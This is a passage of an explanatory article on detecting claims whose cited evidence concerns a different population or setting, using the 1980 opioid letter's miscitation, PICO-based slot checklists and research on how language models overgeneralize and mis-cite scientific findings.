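# Detecting claims grounded in evidence about the wrong population or setting

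## What it means for evidence to be about the wrong population or setting

A claim can cite a real document and report it accurately but still lack support, because the people, treatment or place in the document differ from those in the claim. Evidence reviewers in medicine call this problem indirectness. It has long occurred in human writing, and it now arises in software too, because AI systems answer questions with citations and other programs check them. One well-documented example involves a five-sentence letter about opioid painkillers that the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed in January 1980.

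### The 1980 letter and its citations

Jane Porter and Hershel Jick worked at a Boston programme that monitored drug use in hospital patients. In *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics* (1980), they reported on the files of 39,946 hospitalised medical patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction, one of them major, or roughly one case for every 3,000 patients given a narcotic. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients despite the widespread use of narcotics in hospitals.

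Citations of the letter rose after the long-acting opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 papers that had cited it up to March 2017. Eleven other letters that the journal printed at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing paper portrayed the letter. Of the 608 papers, 439 (72.2%) used it to support the claim that people who take opioids seldom become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. At least 322 papers must have done both, because the two groups add up to 930 and there were only 608 papers.

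These counts measure careless citation well but mismatch more loosely, because a paper about short hospital stays could leave out the word "hospital" without misleading anyone. Drug companies' use of the letter is a less ambiguous case of mismatch. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, searched documents that opioid companies had disclosed in litigation. They found presentations for sales staff that applied findings on acute pain to chronic pain, and a template letter from Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, for answering doctors' worries about addiction. The template misdescribed how long Porter and Jick's patients had been on the drugs. Jick told the Associated Press, in a report carried by CBS News, that the 1980 letter concerned people who got opioids in hospital for a short time and had no bearing on long-term outpatient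 use. In a radio interview, NHPR's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* (2017), he said he would never have published it had he known what would follow.

Later research on chronic pain suggests that the two groups of patients differed greatly. *Prevalence of problematic pharmaceutical opioid use in patients with chronic non-cancer pain* (2024) reviewed 148 studies of people taking opioids for pain that had lasted at least three months. The pooled prevalence of dependence or opioid use disorder was 9.3% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 14.8%), against about 0.03% in the letter. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Porter and Jick counted cases that happened to be recorded in hospital files, while the later researchers used a range of diagnostic tools. Results also varied so much between the later studies that the reviewers urged caution. Some of the gap probably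 comes from how hard people looked for addiction, but 9.3% is still difficult to call rare.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the citations did, but the citation error is the same either way. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing prescribers' fears. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, thought it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on clinical care.

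### Source, target and scope

The *source* is the document that a writer or program cites or retrieves as evidence for a claim, in this case the 1980 letter. The *target* is the population, intervention and setting that the claim, or the reader's question, is about. For a doctor in 1998 who was considering OxyContin for a patient's bad back, the target was outpatients who would take an opioid for months or years. *Scope* is the range of people, interventions, outcomes, places and times that a claim covers, whether stated or implied.

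Doctors and medical researchers describe both studies and questions by four elements: population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). Describing the letter and the later claims this way makes the differences between them easy to find.

| Element | Porter and Jick's letter | A claim about long-term opioids for chronic pain |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Hospitalised medical patients with no history of addiction | Outpatients whose pain has lasted for months or years |
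| Intervention | At least one narcotic preparation in hospital | Regular opioids over a long period |
| Comparison | None | No opioid, or another painkiller |
| Outcome | Reasonably well documented addiction, over an unstated period | Addiction at any point during or after treatment |

PICO has no separate element for setting, so the hospital falls partly under population and partly under intervention, because patients on a ward do not take the drugs home or decide for themselves when to stop.

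*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the target PICO and the best available evidence. The paper is part of the guidance for GRADE, the most widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. According to the paper, a study gives direct evidence only about what its investigators actually did. If they hoped to enroll a mixed population but enrolled only low-risk patients, their evidence is about low-risk patients.

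No study matches its target in every detail, and Guyatt and colleagues advise lowering a certainty rating only where the difference is likely to change the size of the effect. For checking claims, indirectness is therefore best defined narrowly, as a difference between what the researchers studied and the target that lowers confidence that the finding applies. Earlier GRADE guidance, reproduced in MAGICapp's *How to rate indirectness*, gives "applicability" as another name for indirectness in populations and interventions. One of its examples is the use of oseltamivir to prevent avian flu, when the available trials had studied seasonal flu.

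### Four other errors

Several other faults can leave a citation without support, and each calls for a different remedy.

A cited source may be invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that language models still produce references to nonexistent work even when they can search the web. It also cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, in which the share of papers with invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Looking up the reference exposes this error, but Porter and Jick's letter would pass that check because it does appear in the cited journal.

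An indirect source, unlike an irrelevant one, has some bearing on the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives an example of an irrelevant source, in which an answer names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's night-life. A count of addiction among hospital patients is indirect evidence about outpatients. It is weak, but Guyatt and colleagues hold that even very uncertain indirect evidence is better than none. The right response to an indirect source is therefore often to narrow or soften the claim and keep the citation.

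Misquotation is a third fault, and the 1980 letter has also been misquoted. The report on inaccurate citation that CBS News carried opened by describing nearly 40,000 patients "given powerful pain drugs". The programme monitored that many patients, but only 11,882 received a narcotic. *The opioid epidemic*, a review of opioids and the blood-brain barrier, places the four addictions "after leaving the hospital", but Porter and Jick reported nothing about that period. Readers can find both mistakes by comparing the sentences with the letter. The same comparison does not settle a case of indirectness, where the wording may be accurate and the doubt is about whether the finding applies to another population or setting.

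Finally, a study can match its target and still be badly run. Guyatt and colleagues describe a trial that assigned more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden either to be invited to colonoscopy screening or not. Many of those invited did not attend; in Poland only 33% did. The invitation lowered the relative risk of colorectal cancer by 18%. This is indirect evidence for someone deciding whether to have a colonoscopy, because the figure averages over invited people who did not attend. A further analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a 45% reduction for people who do attend. That estimate is more direct but also more open to bias, since people who attend screening may differ in other ways from people who do not. A single score for "evidence quality" would hide this trade-off between directness and risk of bias.

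Porter and Jick's letter has both defects. In *A cautionary tale*, published by the Association of Health Care Journalists, Tara Haelle noted that the letter gives no methods, doses or limitations. David Juurlink, who led the 2017 citation analysis, told the Associated Press that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases, including ones that came to light after discharge. A claim limited to hospital patients would have matched the source but still rested on thin evidence.

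### How software produces and checks citations

Many machine-written citations come from *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches a collection for passages related to a question and a language model writes an answer from them, often with references. In the system that Wallat and colleagues tested, a keyword search fetched 30 passages for each question, a second program reordered them, and the language model received the top five. This kind of search matches passages by topic. Studies of ward patients and studies of people with chronic back pain can both match a question about opioids and addiction, so a search that works well can easily return a study of the wrong group.

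An *attribution metric* scores how well cited sources support the statements that cite them. Two common ones are citation precision, which is the average correctness of an answer's citations, and citation recall, which is the share of all the answer's statements that have a correct citation. Both require a way to decide whether a citation is correct.

Many metrics test whether a source supports a claim by checking for *entailment*. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. These metrics use a natural language inference model, which is a classifier trained to predict whether the source entails the claim. Porter and Jick's letter entails that more than 11,000 of the monitored patients received a narcotic, but it entails nothing about people who took opioids at home.

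Researchers also speak of the "faithfulness" of a cited answer, which can mean either that the answer agrees with the source or that the model relied on the source in producing it. Wallat and colleagues call agreement "correctness" and reserve "faithfulness" for citations that have both properties.

To show that a cited document can agree with a model's answer even if the model didn't rely on it, researchers took short phrases from a model's cited answers, pasted them into documents that had not been cited for those phrases, and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was random and 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model often answers from memory and then looks for a document with matching words. They tested only one model, and altering the documents changed its input, so the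 rates may not apply to other systems.

From here on, faithfulness means agreement with the source. Reliance is a separate property, and it would not have helped in the opioid case, because a doctor who prescribed oxycodone for years based on the 1980 letter was relying on it completely.

### Stated and implied mismatch

A *stated mismatch* occurs when the claim's own words name or cover a population or setting that the source did not study. One example is "addiction is rare in outpatients who take opioids for chronic pain", with a citation to Porter and Jick. The shorter "addiction is rare in patients who take opioids" is also a stated mismatch, because it covers outpatients without mentioning them.

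An *implied mismatch* occurs when an answer repeats a source's finding correctly but applies it to a reader or question that concerns a different population or setting. Suppose someone with chronic back pain asks a chatbot whether taking oxycodone for years is likely to be addictive. The chatbot replies that, among 11,882 hospital patients who had received a narcotic, researchers found four documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it. Porter and Jick's letter supports this reply, but the reply reassures the reader about years of oxycodone use for chronic pain, which Porter and Jick did not examine.

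Real citations are messier, as several that Haelle quotes from the appendix to Leung and colleagues' analysis show. One, from 1998, reads "This pain population with no abuse history is literally at no risk for addiction." That is a stated mismatch if the pain population was not in hospital, and it also exaggerates the result, which included four cases of addiction. A 2014 paper on morphine for cancer patients contains both kinds of mismatch. It first says that medical opioid addiction is very rare, a claim broad enough to cover every patient anywhere. The next sentence gives the count of four in 11,882 more or less correctly, but the paper is about a different group of patients.

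Whether a mismatch is stated or implied also depends on how much of the surrounding text counts as part of the claim. Wallat and colleagues point out that a citation is often attached to only a fragment of the claim. In one of their examples, the cited word is "tallest" and the underlying claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Similarly, if a bare sentence giving the four cases among 11,882 patients appears under the heading "Opioids for chronic pain", a checker who includes the heading in the claim will record a stated mismatch, while one who takes the sentence alone will record an implied one.

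The distinction matters for building a check because an entailment test can catch only one of the two kinds. Porter and Jick's letter does not entail either of the stated examples, so a sound test should reject both, however well existing metrics do this in practice. The letter does entail the chatbot's sentence, so the same test will correctly pass it. Finding the fault there requires the question, or some other record of who is asking and what they mean to do with the answer, in addition to the source and the claim.

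## How often writers and AI models stretch findings beyond the people studied

Few researchers have counted population mismatches directly. Most have counted related faults, such as misquotation or overconfident wording, so their figures give only a rough idea of how common mismatches are. The clearest count for human writers covers an extreme case, in which writers present findings from animals as findings about people.

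### Animal studies in press releases and the news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. Of the releases, 105 covered studies of animals, cells or computer simulations. Coders recorded whether the main statements in these releases and the related news stories were explicitly about non-humans, implicitly about people or explicitly about people. A sentence about how "a pregnant mother's stress level" affects her baby's brain counted as implicitly human.

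Of the 105 releases, 38 (36%) applied the findings to humans more than the article did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 86% of news stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not. The size of this link is uncertain (odds ratio 56, 95% confidence interval 15 to 211) because only 48 of the 105 releases led to any news. Exaggeration had no clear effect on coverage. Half of the exaggerated releases got at least one story, compared with 43% of the others.

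The study was observational, so some journalists might have made the same leap from the article alone. Still, the gap between 86% and 10% suggests that much of the error was there before journalists started writing. Sumner and colleagues also think their rates are too low, because they used the journal article as the baseline, so a release that repeated an overreaching claim from the article counted as accurate.

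Evidence from other samples is patchier. The same group studied press releases about journal articles in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), but only one exaggerated release on a non-human study had any news coverage, so they could not repeat the comparison. According to *Clinical impact of high-profile animal-based research reported in the UK national press*, Woloshin and colleagues had earlier judged that 41% of American academic medical centres' press releases on animal studies exaggerated the importance of the findings, against 18% of their releases on human studies.

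### Misquotation in medical papers

Medical authors also misreport their sources fairly often, even though they write for colleagues who can look them up. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations, each checked against the work cited. A "quotation" here is any claim with a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words. The pooled error rate was 16.9% (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%), and 8.0% of quotations had a major error. In one major error, an author stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the condition. A typical minor error was "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

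The rates varied widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study could find anything from 5% to 46%. They saw no improvement in quotations published between 1984 and 2022. Their earlier review, Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the rate at 25.4%, but the drop since then comes from a change in method. Some investigators had counted references instead of quotations, and the new analysis allows for authors who cite the same reference several times. The new method gives a rate of 17.0% for the older set of studies.

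Wrong-population errors are not counted separately in these totals. A stated mismatch would probably count as a major or minor error, depending on how badly the checker thought it misrepresented the source. An implied mismatch would usually pass, because the author has reported the finding correctly. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". He thus listed misquotation separately from indirectness. Baethge and Jergas also left out studies of citations to a single paper, which would exclude the analysis of the 1980 opioid letter.

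### Summaries written by language models

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether ten language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek, widen conclusions when they summarise research. Of the 4,900 summaries they collected, 4,300 were based on 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were based on 100 full medical articles.

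Coders looked for three kinds of broad statement about results:

- An unquantified statement, which linguists call a generic, describes a whole category without "some", "many" or a number. "Parental warmth is protective" is an example.
- A present-tense statement extends a result beyond the sample. "The drug reduces pain" covers more than "the drug reduced pain".
- A recommendation turns a finding into advice, as when "patients benefited from the therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend the therapy".

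The coders classed a text's conclusions as "generalized" if it contained even one such statement, so a text with more sentences about results had more chances to qualify. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and agreed closely with the original coders (kappa 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Each model summarised the 100 medical abstracts, and the table gives the share of its summaries with at least one broad conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts already had one. A dash marks a combination that Peters and Chin-Yee did not test.

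| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

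The study's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These percentages are net increases over the 20 abstracts that were already broad. DeepSeek's 46 broad summaries minus 20 gives 26, and LLaMA's 93 minus 20 gives 73. The range reflects differences between prompts as well as models, since DeepSeek alone runs from 26% to 67%.

Medical abstracts account for nearly all the broadening. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 had a broad conclusion, 88 of them among the 100 from general science journals and 20 among the 100 from medical journals. Given the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo raised the general science count only to 91 but the medical count to 50. Medical journals favour cautious, past-tense conclusions, and the models often dropped that style.

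Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science, because no version's summaries differed significantly in scope from the original texts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened the findings of 22 medical abstracts and narrowed those of two. Chance would very rarely produce such an uneven split, although the model fell just short of significance in their regression. The share of broad summaries also rose with each Claude version, from 19% to 31% to 40%. It rose from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3 and from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT-4o, then fell for ChatGPT-4.5. Some of these differences may come from the settings, because the researchers used some models through an API and others through a website.

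#### Comparison with expert summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise new studies for other doctors. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

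The 4.85 is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean broad conclusions were nearly five times as common, although the paper's abstract says so. If 30% of the specialists' summaries had contained one, for instance, the ratio would imply that roughly two-thirds of the models' summaries did. The figure also pools models with very different results. Their coefficients convert to an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and about 29 for DeepSeek.

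Specialists who write for doctors are a high standard to compare the models with. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers have stronger reasons to promote a finding, and judging by the British press releases, the models would probably have looked better if compared with press officers.

#### Temperature and prompts

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At temperature 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. People who use a chatbot through its website often cannot change this setting.

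Telling a model not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction works like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. They tried only one wording, which did not mention scope. A prompt that asked the model to keep the study's population, dose and duration might do better.

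### Broad wording and the wrong population

The three codes describe grammar, so a sentence can count as broader even when its population stays the same. In most of the nine randomly chosen examples of broadening that Peters and Chin-Yee print, the summary names the same group as the abstract. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less obesity-related cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the population. The coders counted the change as broadening, though a reader would still learn which group the finding was about.

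In another example, the population does change. The abstract reported a comparison of aspirin with enoxaparin for preventing blood clots in patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. LLaMA 3.3 generalized this to the claim that enoxaparin is more effective after hip or knee replacement, which also covers people who need a new hip because of a fracture.

Claims can also leave out the limits on the treatment. In one trial, dulaglutide at two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. In PICO terms, the output kept the population but left out the comparison and the intervention's dose and duration.

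The codes can also miss a real mismatch. The sentence "Addiction was rare among outpatients who took opioids", with a citation to the 1980 letter, would count as restricted because it is descriptive and in the past tense. The rates in the table are therefore best read as measuring how often models drop limiting language. Models may apply evidence to the wrong population much more or less often than that.

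Another limitation is that Peters and Chin-Yee took the original text as the standard and did not ask whether a broader conclusion was justified. Grawitch objects in a blog post, *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, that they had no principled way to tell an exaggeration from a plausible inference. This is a fair objection to calling every broad summary a mistake, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that general conclusions are often warranted. The objection matters less for checking citations, because if a summary attributes a conclusion to a study whose authors did not draw it, the attribution is wrong even if the conclusion is true.

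If the original paper's claim is too broad, a faithful summary will repeat the error. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI-evaluation papers generalize from tests of particular models to AI as a whole. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model rated the main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. That study used one model and a small set of journals from one publisher, but it suggests that a checker who compares a claim only with the abstract will miss some overstatement.

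Unquantified wording still matters because many readers assume it applies broadly. In Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), *Generics in science communication*, 432 people rated how widely research conclusions applied, on a scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Each conclusion appeared in unquantified, past-tense and hedged versions. Laypeople read the unquantified versions more broadly than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings. A specialist may therefore write "statins reduce cardiovascular events" with a particular group of patients in mind, and a layperson or a model may apply it to nearly everyone.

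### Models since March 2025

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated their summary test on later models, so current models' rates of overgeneralization on it are unknown. Several studies from 2026 measured related faults, with mixed results.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings or rewrite them as news, then had another model judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain. In the news rewrites, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the certainty of 49.9% of findings and Claude Opus 4.7 raised it for 31.7%. GPT-5.4 raised it for only 15.1% and lowered it for about twice as many.

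Certainty and scope are different properties. "May help older women" and "helps older women" differ in certainty but concern the same people. The results for LLaMA 3.3 support this distinction. It was the worst model in the 2025 summary test, but it raised and lowered certainty about equally often in the single-sentence scientific tasks.

Belem and colleagues' results also suggest that the 2025 advice on settings and prompts is less general than it seemed. Setting the temperature to 0 increased distortion, mostly by making the text more certain. Instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%, averaged across models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their findings may both be right. A low temperature or a careful prompt therefore needs testing on the task it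 will be used for.

Some recent models err towards caution. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models paragraphs from computer science papers and asked them to revise the text so that it would hold up under peer review. GPT-4o weakened 15% of the human authors' claims or limited them to the tested settings, while GPT-6 Astra did so for 38% and retracted another 7.9%. GPT-6 Astra made much the same changes when asked for scientific accuracy, but not when asked to polish the text.

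Narrower wording may still leave unclear whom a finding is about. Some of the qualifications that Liao and colleagues counted, for example, restrict a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. Two doctoral students who compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers found that the retractions mostly corrected real overstatement, but most of the added qualifications were redundant.

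The closest recent test to one of population mismatch examined how well cited papers fit a question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading AI systems whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers on language modelling. Zyskind then compared what the answers implied about each cited paper with what the paper covered. A "near-match claim" presented a paper as answering the question fully or differing in only one of four core parts: the task or setting, the method, the outcome and the study design. These parts resemble PICO.

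Of 43 claims by AI systems that a paper closely matched a question, 34 (79%) were wrong because the paper differed from the question in several core parts or was even further from it. In one case, GPT-6 Sol said that a question about predicting what personal information people will share had been substantially studied, but the paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used far more of each user's history. The 79% covers only papers that the systems presented as close matches, so it is not the share of all citations that mislead. The questions were also chosen because they were new, so truly close papers would be scarce.

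When Zyskind asked the same systems to check each paper separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger test, Zyskind altered questions that published papers had answered. Three of the systems rejected 120 of 138 wrong near-match claims about the more heavily altered questions, and they kept 230 of 245 correct claims about questions with one changed part. But how the check is set up matters. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) found that four judge models often approved rewrites that had turned "some" into "all" or made similar changes, and that a short checklist greatly reduced these errors.

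## Writing down whom the claim is about and whom the source studied

Zyskind's and Kaliutau's tests suggest that models catch more mismatches when they check one paper at a time and work from a short checklist. A natural checklist is a set of slots that the checker fills in once for the claim and once for the source, then compares. For medical claims, the slots are the four PICO elements, the setting and the date. The intervention slot should include the dose and duration, because a drug that works at one dose may do nothing at another.

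Suppose a council in Wales asks an AI system in 2026 whether to pay for exercise classes for older residents. The system replies that "a six-month course of weekly balance classes prevents injuries from falls in people over 75" and cites a trial. The claim and the trial are both invented for this example, and they relate differently in each slot.

| Slot | Claim and question | Trial | Trial compared with claim |
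|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People over 75 | Women aged 70 to 85 who had fallen in the past year | Overlapping |
| Intervention and dose | Weekly balance classes for six months | Weekly balance classes for six months | Same |
| Comparison | Not stated | A leaflet about safety at home | Unknown |
| Outcome | Injuries from falls | All falls, with or without injury | Broader |
| Setting | Wales (from the question) | Community centres in Cardiff and Swansea | Narrower |
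| Date | 2026 onwards (from the question) | 2009 to 2011 | Disjoint |

The last column compares the cases that the source covers with the cases that the target covers:

- **Same:** the source and the target cover exactly the same cases.
- **Narrower:** the source covers only part of the target.
- **Broader:** the source covers the whole target and other cases too.
- **Overlapping:** they share some cases, and each also has cases that the other lacks.
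- **Disjoint:** they have no cases in common.
- **Unknown:** the texts do not give enough information to tell.

A broader source's result may not hold for the target, even though the source includes it, because the result is an average over everyone and everything the source covers. For example, balance classes might prevent many harmless stumbles and leave the falls that break bones as common as before. A disjoint slot may be harmless, since balance classes probably work much as they did in 2010. Whether a difference matters is a separate judgement, and the checker should record the relation first.

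Population usually needs several slots. In the example, the two age ranges overlap, but the trial is narrower on sex (women only) and on history (a fall in the past year). The relation for the whole population is disjoint if any part is disjoint. Otherwise, it is unknown if any part is unknown. If some parts are narrower and the rest are the same, the whole is narrower, and the same rule applies to broader. Any other mixture is overlapping. Keeping the parts on record is also useful, because the council could not tell from the word "overlapping" alone that the trial left out men.

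### Where slots hide

The claim "Statins prevent strokes" specifies only the intervention and the outcome. It leaves out the kind of patient, the dose, the alternative treatment and the number of years. The user's question may supply some of these. If someone has asked whether their 82-year-old mother, who has never had heart trouble, should start taking a statin, the claim is about an 82-year-old woman without heart disease, even if the answer never mentions age.

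The checker therefore needs one set of target slots for what the claim's words cover, to catch stated mismatches, and another for what the question is about, to catch implied mismatches.

Without clear instructions, people mix up whom a claim is about and whom its source studied. In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) asked ten annotators to judge AI answers to infrastructure planners' questions about natural hazards. When an answer discussed several hazards, some annotators judged only the hazard in the question, while others accepted support for any hazard in the answer.

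Slots can be hard to fill from the source too. An abstract may describe the participants as "adults with type 2 diabetes" when the methods section excludes everyone with kidney disease. A checker that reads only the abstract would record too broad a population and might miss a mismatch. High scores on fields that appear in the abstract don't show that a model can find such exclusions. Challener and O'Horo (2026) make this point in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, about a trial that reported perfect extraction. The model read the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in fields such as time, place and person, which could all easily have come from the abstract.

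One remedy is to read each paper's full text and, when only the abstract is available, report those results separately. The literature review system in *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this, sending a model up to 400,000 characters of each paper.

Even the methods section describes only the people who could have joined a study, but as Guyatt and colleagues point out, the evidence is about those who did. If the balance trial accepted women up to 85 but nearly all its participants were under 78, it offers little evidence about women in their eighties. The table of participants' characteristics at the start of the study is usually the best place to find who took part. The eligibility criteria are still useful for exclusions, which that table may not show.

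### Some, most or all

An unquantified claim such as "statins prevent strokes" has no stated population, and it could be about some kinds of patient, most kinds of adult, or all adults. Suppose the cited trial found that statins reduced strokes among people who had already had a heart attack. The trial supports the first reading, but it doesn't by itself establish the second, and still less the third. Whether the claim is supported therefore depends on the reading, even when the wording of the claim and the source stays the same.

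These words should refer to groups of patients, not to individuals. If a statin lowers the risk of a stroke over five years from 4% to 3%, about one patient in 100 avoids a stroke by taking it. The drug prevents strokes in the group, but most people who take it would not have had one anyway.

Writers use unquantified statements in all three ways. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) put "all", "most" and "some" in front of such sentences from web pages and Reddit and measured which word made the rest of the sentence easiest for a language model to predict. "All" and "most" each worked best for about 40% of sentences, and "some" for about 18%, including "Berries are toxic to humans but loved by birds." Predictability is only a rough guide to what a writer meant, and scientific papers may differ from web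 pages and Reddit, but the results make it unlikely that one reading fits every sentence.

Readers also differ in how broadly they interpret unquantified conclusions. On the five-point scale that Peters and colleagues used, biomedical researchers' ratings of these conclusions were about half a point below laypeople's, and DeepSeek-V3.1's were about half a point above. A model that checks citations may therefore read a claim about a point more broadly than the researcher who wrote it. Models may also be more likely than people to use unquantified wording. When asked for the best way to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose that wording in 52% of its responses, compared with 6% of people's responses.

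In answers to the general public, a sensible default is to read a claim as meaning "most". Checkers who always assumed "all" would reject nearly every claim, because every study leaves somebody out, and they would accept nearly every claim if they always assumed "some". A specialist audience may justify a narrower default. Checkers should record which reading they used, so that two who disagree can see whether they disagree about the evidence or only about the wording.

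### What to do with a blank slot

A blank means different things for a claim and for a source. If a paper doesn't report its participants' ages, the right entry is "unknown". A claim that doesn't mention age usually covers all ages, unless the context narrows it. A checker that enters "unknown" in both cases will miss many stated mismatches, because the broadest claims have the most blanks.

A blank can also mean that the software missed something. In *EviSearch*, Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a system that fills 133 fields from each report of a prostate cancer trial. They tried a version that deleted any value that a second reading of the cited page did not reproduce, but 53% of the deleted values were correct. The version they kept can mark a field "not reported" only if it lists the pages it read and what they contain on the subject.

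The opposite risk is that the model guesses, so Xue and colleagues tell it to leave a field empty unless the paper states or necessarily implies a value. *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (2026) describes a classifier that answers "yes", "maybe" or "no" on whether an abstract fits each PICO element of a review. "Maybe" is useful for borderline cases because it marks the papers that need a closer look.

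#### How SCORE treats missing details and locations

Shomee and colleagues' SCORE evaluator takes another approach to blanks, which is to leave them out. It splits an answer into single claims, and language models judge four details of each one: the hazard, location, timeline and intensity. The judges write "yes" if the claim gives the detail and the retrieved sources support it, "no" if the sources do not support it, and "n/a" if the claim doesn't mention it. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. After averaging each detail across the claims that mention it, SCORE combines the averages as follows:

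score = (sum of weight × average) ÷ (sum of weights)

The weights are 0.6 for hazard, 0.2 for location, and 0.1 each for timeline and intensity. Both sums leave out any detail the answer never mentions. Shomee and colleagues chose this rule so that an answer would not lose marks for details that rarely come up.

Under this rule, a writer can raise an answer's score by deleting a location that the sources don't support. An answer that names the right hazard and an unsupported location, with no timeline or intensity, scores (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Without the location, it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or 1, even though the score is meant to measure specificity and the answer is now vaguer. The rule also misses implied mismatches, because an answer to a planner in San Diego can rest on evidence from Florida and lose no points as long as it doesn't name a place.

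SCORE's handling of location shows why the size of the categories matters. Human annotators were told to accept any match at the level of the US state, because matching by county or city was considered too hard to assess. Under that rule, a study of wildfires in Siskiyou County, on the Oregon border, could support a claim about San Diego. Matching by state may be fine for a claim about state law but not for one about vegetation or weather.

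Annotators disagreed most about timelines. Two annotators judged each of 50 answers and gave the same label for hazard in 92% of cases, location in 86%, intensity in 78% and timeline in 52%. One answer predicted effects over the "next 30–50 years", a range that did not appear in the sources. The annotators labelled it "yes" because the answer gave a timeline, GPT-4o labelled it "n/a" because the timeline was vague, and Qwen3-8B labelled it "no" because the sources did not support it. Qwen's label is correct under SCORE's definitions, so better examples in the instructions might have resolved the disagreement.

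### How accurately models fill the slots

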